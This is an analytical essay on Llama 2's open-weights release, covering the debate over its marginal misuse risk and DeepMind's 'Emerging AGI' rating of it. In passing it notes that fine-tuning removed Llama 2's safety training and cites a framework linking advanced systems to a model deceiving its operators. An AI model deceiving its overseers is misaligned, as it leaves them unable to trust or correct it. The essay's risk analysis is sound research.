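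Later that month protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office (beSpacific, *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*). In *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation*, the organisers demanded that Meta stop releasing weights and accept responsibility for harm its models caused. They argued for acting before the next release because future models would have more dangerous abilities. Supporters of openness answered at the end of October with Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models but noted that the same was true of proprietary ones. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection from large-scale harm.

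The exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg came closest to the real disagreement. Harris had shown that the altered model would answer. Zuckerberg replied that the answer added nothing, but neither had measured whether it did.

### How much risk the release added

The dispute is over what researchers call marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and sources. A fraudster can write a deceptive email without Llama 2, and spam filters stop many such emails whether a person or a model wrote them, so the marginal risk is the additional fraud that succeeds because the model is available.

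Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. The analyst first describes the threat and who might carry it out, then establishes how serious the threat is without open models and how well existing defences work. The next two steps are to present evidence that open models increase the threat and to judge how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

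Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, against the steps needed to show that open models increase risk. They found six incomplete. None of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, though that does not make them wrong. On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information they would need.

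"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had free tools for this, no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model, and defenders could run the same models on their own code. It judged the risk considerable for fake intimate images of real people, because people could adapt open image generators to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop, and victims had already suffered. The clearest evidence of harm from open weights therefore came from image generators, and Llama 2 cannot make images.

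One of the paper's 25 contributors worked at Meta, and others worked at organisations with a stake in openness, including Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. But anyone can check the paper's main finding, that evidence was missing, by reading the seven studies. The contributors also acknowledge that their method leaves out risks nobody has thought of and does not weigh harms against benefits, and that they did not apply it to scenarios in which AI escapes human control.

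The US government came to a similar view in July 2024, after the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied open weights on President Biden's orders. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concludes that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It was less sure about cyberattacks, and cited a case in which Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login credentials. It recommended that the government gather evidence, set thresholds and be ready to restrict later models. The study excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it did not cover the 7B version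 of Llama 2, which was the most downloaded.

NTIA also identified a weakness in waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may find proof that a model is dangerous only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it. Seger and colleagues had argued in 2023 that developers should assume the next generation might be dangerous, because people had often discovered what a model could do only after it was in use. Under that approach, the developer has to show that a release is safe enough, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence that open models add harm. When evidence is limited, the choice between these burdens of proof can determine whether a release seems justified.

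Whether a release looks safe also depends on the baseline. NTIA counted only the risks that a new release would add to those of models already available. This is sensible for a single decision, since banning a model does little good if people can download an equally dangerous one, but it can mislead over a series of releases. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes this test, even though the total increase after ten releases may be large. Clegg's remark that other companies were releasing models anyway has the same weakness. NTIA itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

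The evidence on Llama 2 itself favours Meta's view that the release was safe. The best explanation is Clegg's, that the models were not good enough to be very dangerous. Safety training can't be the reason, because people could remove it, and neither can the community's fixes, because they did not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

### Whether the answer holds for stronger models

The argument that open weights are safe because the models are weak stops holding as models improve. Meta limited its claim to "today's AI models", and Zuckerberg told the Senate forum that the company would reconsider if systems came close to superintelligence. The reassuring findings had similar limits. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, so their low estimate of the risk applies to the models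 of early 2024.

Seger and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2023 assessment that language models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become serious in two to three years. In May 2025, roughly when it had expected the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people trying to make biological weapons. Zuckerberg's reply to Harris, that the information was already online, is much less convincing for a model that might give such help. Because Claude Opus 4 was closed, Anthropic could monitor its use and strengthen the protections later, which the developer of an equally capable open model could not do once people had the weights.

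Developers have also begun to run the test that was missing in 2023. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might, and tested the result. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. This test provides far better evidence for a decision to release than refusal rates do, because it measures the model that a malicious user could end up with. The result still depends on OpenAI's own thresholds and on its staff having tried as hard as an attacker would. The comparison with other open models also has the same problem as NTIA's baseline, because a long series of small increases could pass one at a time.

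Closed models usually reach a new level of ability first, which gives governments some warning. NTIA expected open models to match them within months or years and recommended measuring the delay. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, but it used a different measure, so the two figures can't be compared to tell how fast the gap closed. If a closed model proves dangerous, the lag is roughly how long governments and companies have to prepare before anyone can download a similar model.

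## What the "Emerging AGI" rating says about Llama 2

Deciding when a model is too capable to release requires some scale of capability. Four months after Llama 2 came out, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Their paper, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), lists Llama 2 as an example of "Emerging AGI", the lowest level for a general AI system.

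### The levels

Morris and colleagues rate systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
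|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | Not yet achieved |
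| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays Go | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Not yet achieved |

Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso". The new name appears in the September 2025 revision of the conference version, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024).

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is measured against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 uses unskilled people instead and therefore covers a wide range of ability. Most adults cannot translate Japanese at all, for example, so a system that conveys the gist of a text already outperforms an unskilled person. It would be rated Emerging until it matched the median adult who can translate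 Japanese, which would make it Competent.

### Why Llama 2 came out as Emerging

Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of September 2023 as a group, naming ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Bard and Llama 2. They judged these models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on getting facts right. They rated the group Emerging overall because a system's overall level is the highest one it reaches on most tasks.

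Suppose a model is rated on ten tasks. It is Competent at two, writing short essays and simple code, and Emerging at the other eight. Its overall level is Emerging because it meets the Competent standard on only two tasks. Becoming the best essay writer in the world would raise its average performance but not its overall level.

How far this model is from Competent depends on what "most" means. If it means a simple majority, the model must become Competent at four more tasks. Morris and colleagues do not set a figure but expect it to be "a very high percentage". They mention 90% as a possible rule, which would require seven more tasks. Under that rule, a model that was Competent at eight tasks out of ten would still be Emerging.

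The explanation for the group's rating fits Llama 2 loosely. Even the 70B model solved fewer than a third of the short programming tasks in Meta's tests. It may therefore not have been Competent at simple code, but its overall rating would still be Emerging AGI.

The table also lists language models in its narrow column, as Competent at a subset of tasks. This may be why *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the rating as "Competent" narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI". But Morris and colleagues applied both labels, rating the models Competent on their best tasks and Emerging AGI as a whole.

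### Whether the models of 2023 were already AGI

Morris and colleagues write that Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, so their "Emerging AGI" rating did not mean that AGI had arrived. They place OpenAI's definition of AGI (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) higher, at Exceptional AGI.

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers far surpassed it. They thought generality was the key property, and that the models had it in five respects: topics,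 tasks, types of input and output, languages, and the ability to learn from a prompt. Llama 2 is weak in two of these respects, since it handles only text and nearly 90% of its training data was English.

Morris and colleagues replied that generality must come with performance, and that a model's generality is not yet good enough if it can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct. This is persuasive for Llama 2, because even the 70B model got more than two in five school mathematics problems wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged such errors, but argued that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence. But Competent AGI requires only the performance of a median skilled adult on most tasks, which is much less than superintelligence.

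The disagreement was partly about the meaning of "AGI". Morris and colleagues placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging level, so both sides could accept that Llama 2 met that definition.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, rejected the essay outright. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), they objected that language models could not reliably count, follow the rules of chess or avoid making things up. Marcus also reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked on the levels, agreed that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had lowered the bar for AGI.

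Marcus soon made the same complaint about Legg in *no virginia agi is not imminent*, describing Legg's 2023 standard as beating most untrained people most of the time. Marcus's own definition required resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. His complaint applies better to Emerging AGI than to Competent AGI, which uses skilled adults as the standard.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the concept behind the rating. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She argued that different problems require different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, a single level for a whole system means little,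 though ratings for particular tasks could still be useful.

The dispute continued into 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* that year by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that by reasonable standards some artificial systems are now generally intelligent. They were writing about far stronger models, so their argument does little to show that Llama 2 qualified.

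### How firm the rating is

The placements are approximate, and in the 2023 version Morris and colleagues based them on the literature and their experience with the systems. They proposed no benchmark, because choosing the tasks is complex and they wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part. Llama 2's level is therefore an informed judgement rather than a measurement. They also did not specify which Llama 2 model they meant, although the 7B base model and the 70B chat model differ greatly in capability.

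Scientific American noted that the proposal did not establish which tasks to use, how many tasks a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, or how to measure human skill. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the work, told the magazine that finding the right tasks was "an active area of research". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubted that popular tests such as the bar exam would be adequate, since a machine that passes may lack the wider abilities of a person with the same score.

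DeepMind's researchers also rated their own company's products, Bard and Gemini, and gave them the same level as competing products. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. It does not treat this as evidence of a strategic motive.

A single level can cover very different systems. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* put GPT-4 at Level 1 too, even though it scored much higher than Llama 2 on tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers a finer scale that weights ten cognitive abilities equally and defines AGI as 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

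Llama 2's place in the general column is also debatable, because that column requires metacognitive abilities. Llama 2 can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered this especially important because it extends a model's range to any task a user can describe. But the weights do not change, so Llama 2 retains nothing once the examples leave its context of 4,096 tokens. A developer can make the skill permanent by fine-tuning the model, but then the developer, rather than the model, arranges the training.

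In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind paper to which Morris and Legg contributed, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) accept in-context learning as a form of learning but add that robust systems should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. Llama 2 doesn't meet that standard, yet it is too versatile for the narrow column. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the choice between "narrow" and "general" for this kind of reason and proposed five degrees of generality. One of the degrees in their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), requires an agent to operate successfully across most areas of human cognitive work.

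### Risk and autonomy

Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with economic disruption and job losses, and Exceptional AGI and superintelligence with many of the most extreme dangers, such as a system deceiving its operators. Below Expert AGI, they think risks probably "stem more from human actions", including accidental and malicious misuse.

"Levels of AGI" grades autonomy separately, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is fully autonomous. It says people could probably use an Emerging AGI as a "consultant", which does substantial work only when someone asks, such as summarising documents, and could possibly use one as a "collaborator" on equal terms. More capable systems make greater autonomy practical, but designers and users decide how much to allow. The risks of a consultant include people trusting it too much or using it to manipulate others.

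This account is consistent with the evidence that Llama 2 was not very dangerous, but it does not settle whether Meta was right to release the weights. If harm comes mainly from people, a developer's control over how they use its model matters more. The levels do not measure that control, so ChatGPT and the downloadable Llama 2 are both rated "Emerging AGI".

A model with a low overall level can still have a dangerous skill. It may be Emerging at most tasks but Expert at a few, and Morris and colleagues warn about systems that acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Anyone with the weights could train a model further in one dangerous skill, or build it into a more autonomous system, without improving it at most other tasks. This would increase the risk but leave the model's overall level the same.

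### How DeepMind has developed the framework

The September 2025 revision did not reassess the models. It still describes language models as of September 2023, and its table has the same general examples as the earlier version. The words "not yet achieved" beside Competent AGI are therefore weak evidence about the models of 2025.

In January 2026 DeepMind researchers addressed the unevenness that an overall level hides. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure how far a model's score $x$ lies from the human average $\mu$ in units of the human standard deviation $\sigma$:

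$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

On a 2025 mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives $z = 1.99$. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives $z = -1.02$. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model was in roughly the top 3% on mathematics and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher on both and exceeded the human average on the puzzles. The researchers used these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tests are far too few for an overall rating.

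In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a fuller way to measure progress towards AGI. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning and memory;
- reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning;
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others.

Testers would give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so it could not have trained on the answers. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they would plot the share of people the system outperformed on each faculty.

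The new sample differs from the comparison group for Level 2 and above, which consists of people with the relevant skill, so a system at the new sample's 50th percentile would not necessarily be Competent. Burnell and colleagues plotted only hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the existing tests of learning and metacognition, the abilities that make Llama 2's place in the general column doubtful. Once such tests exist, researchers could still use them on Llama 2 because its weights remain available.

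The closest thing to a newer rating comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind report from June 2026. Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on the levels, also contributed to the report. *From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". This implies that the best models of mid-2026 were still Emerging AGI, like Llama 2, although the report does not assign levels to particular models. If that was still true in December, Level 1 covered the whole 67-point rise on Epoch AI's index since Llama 2.
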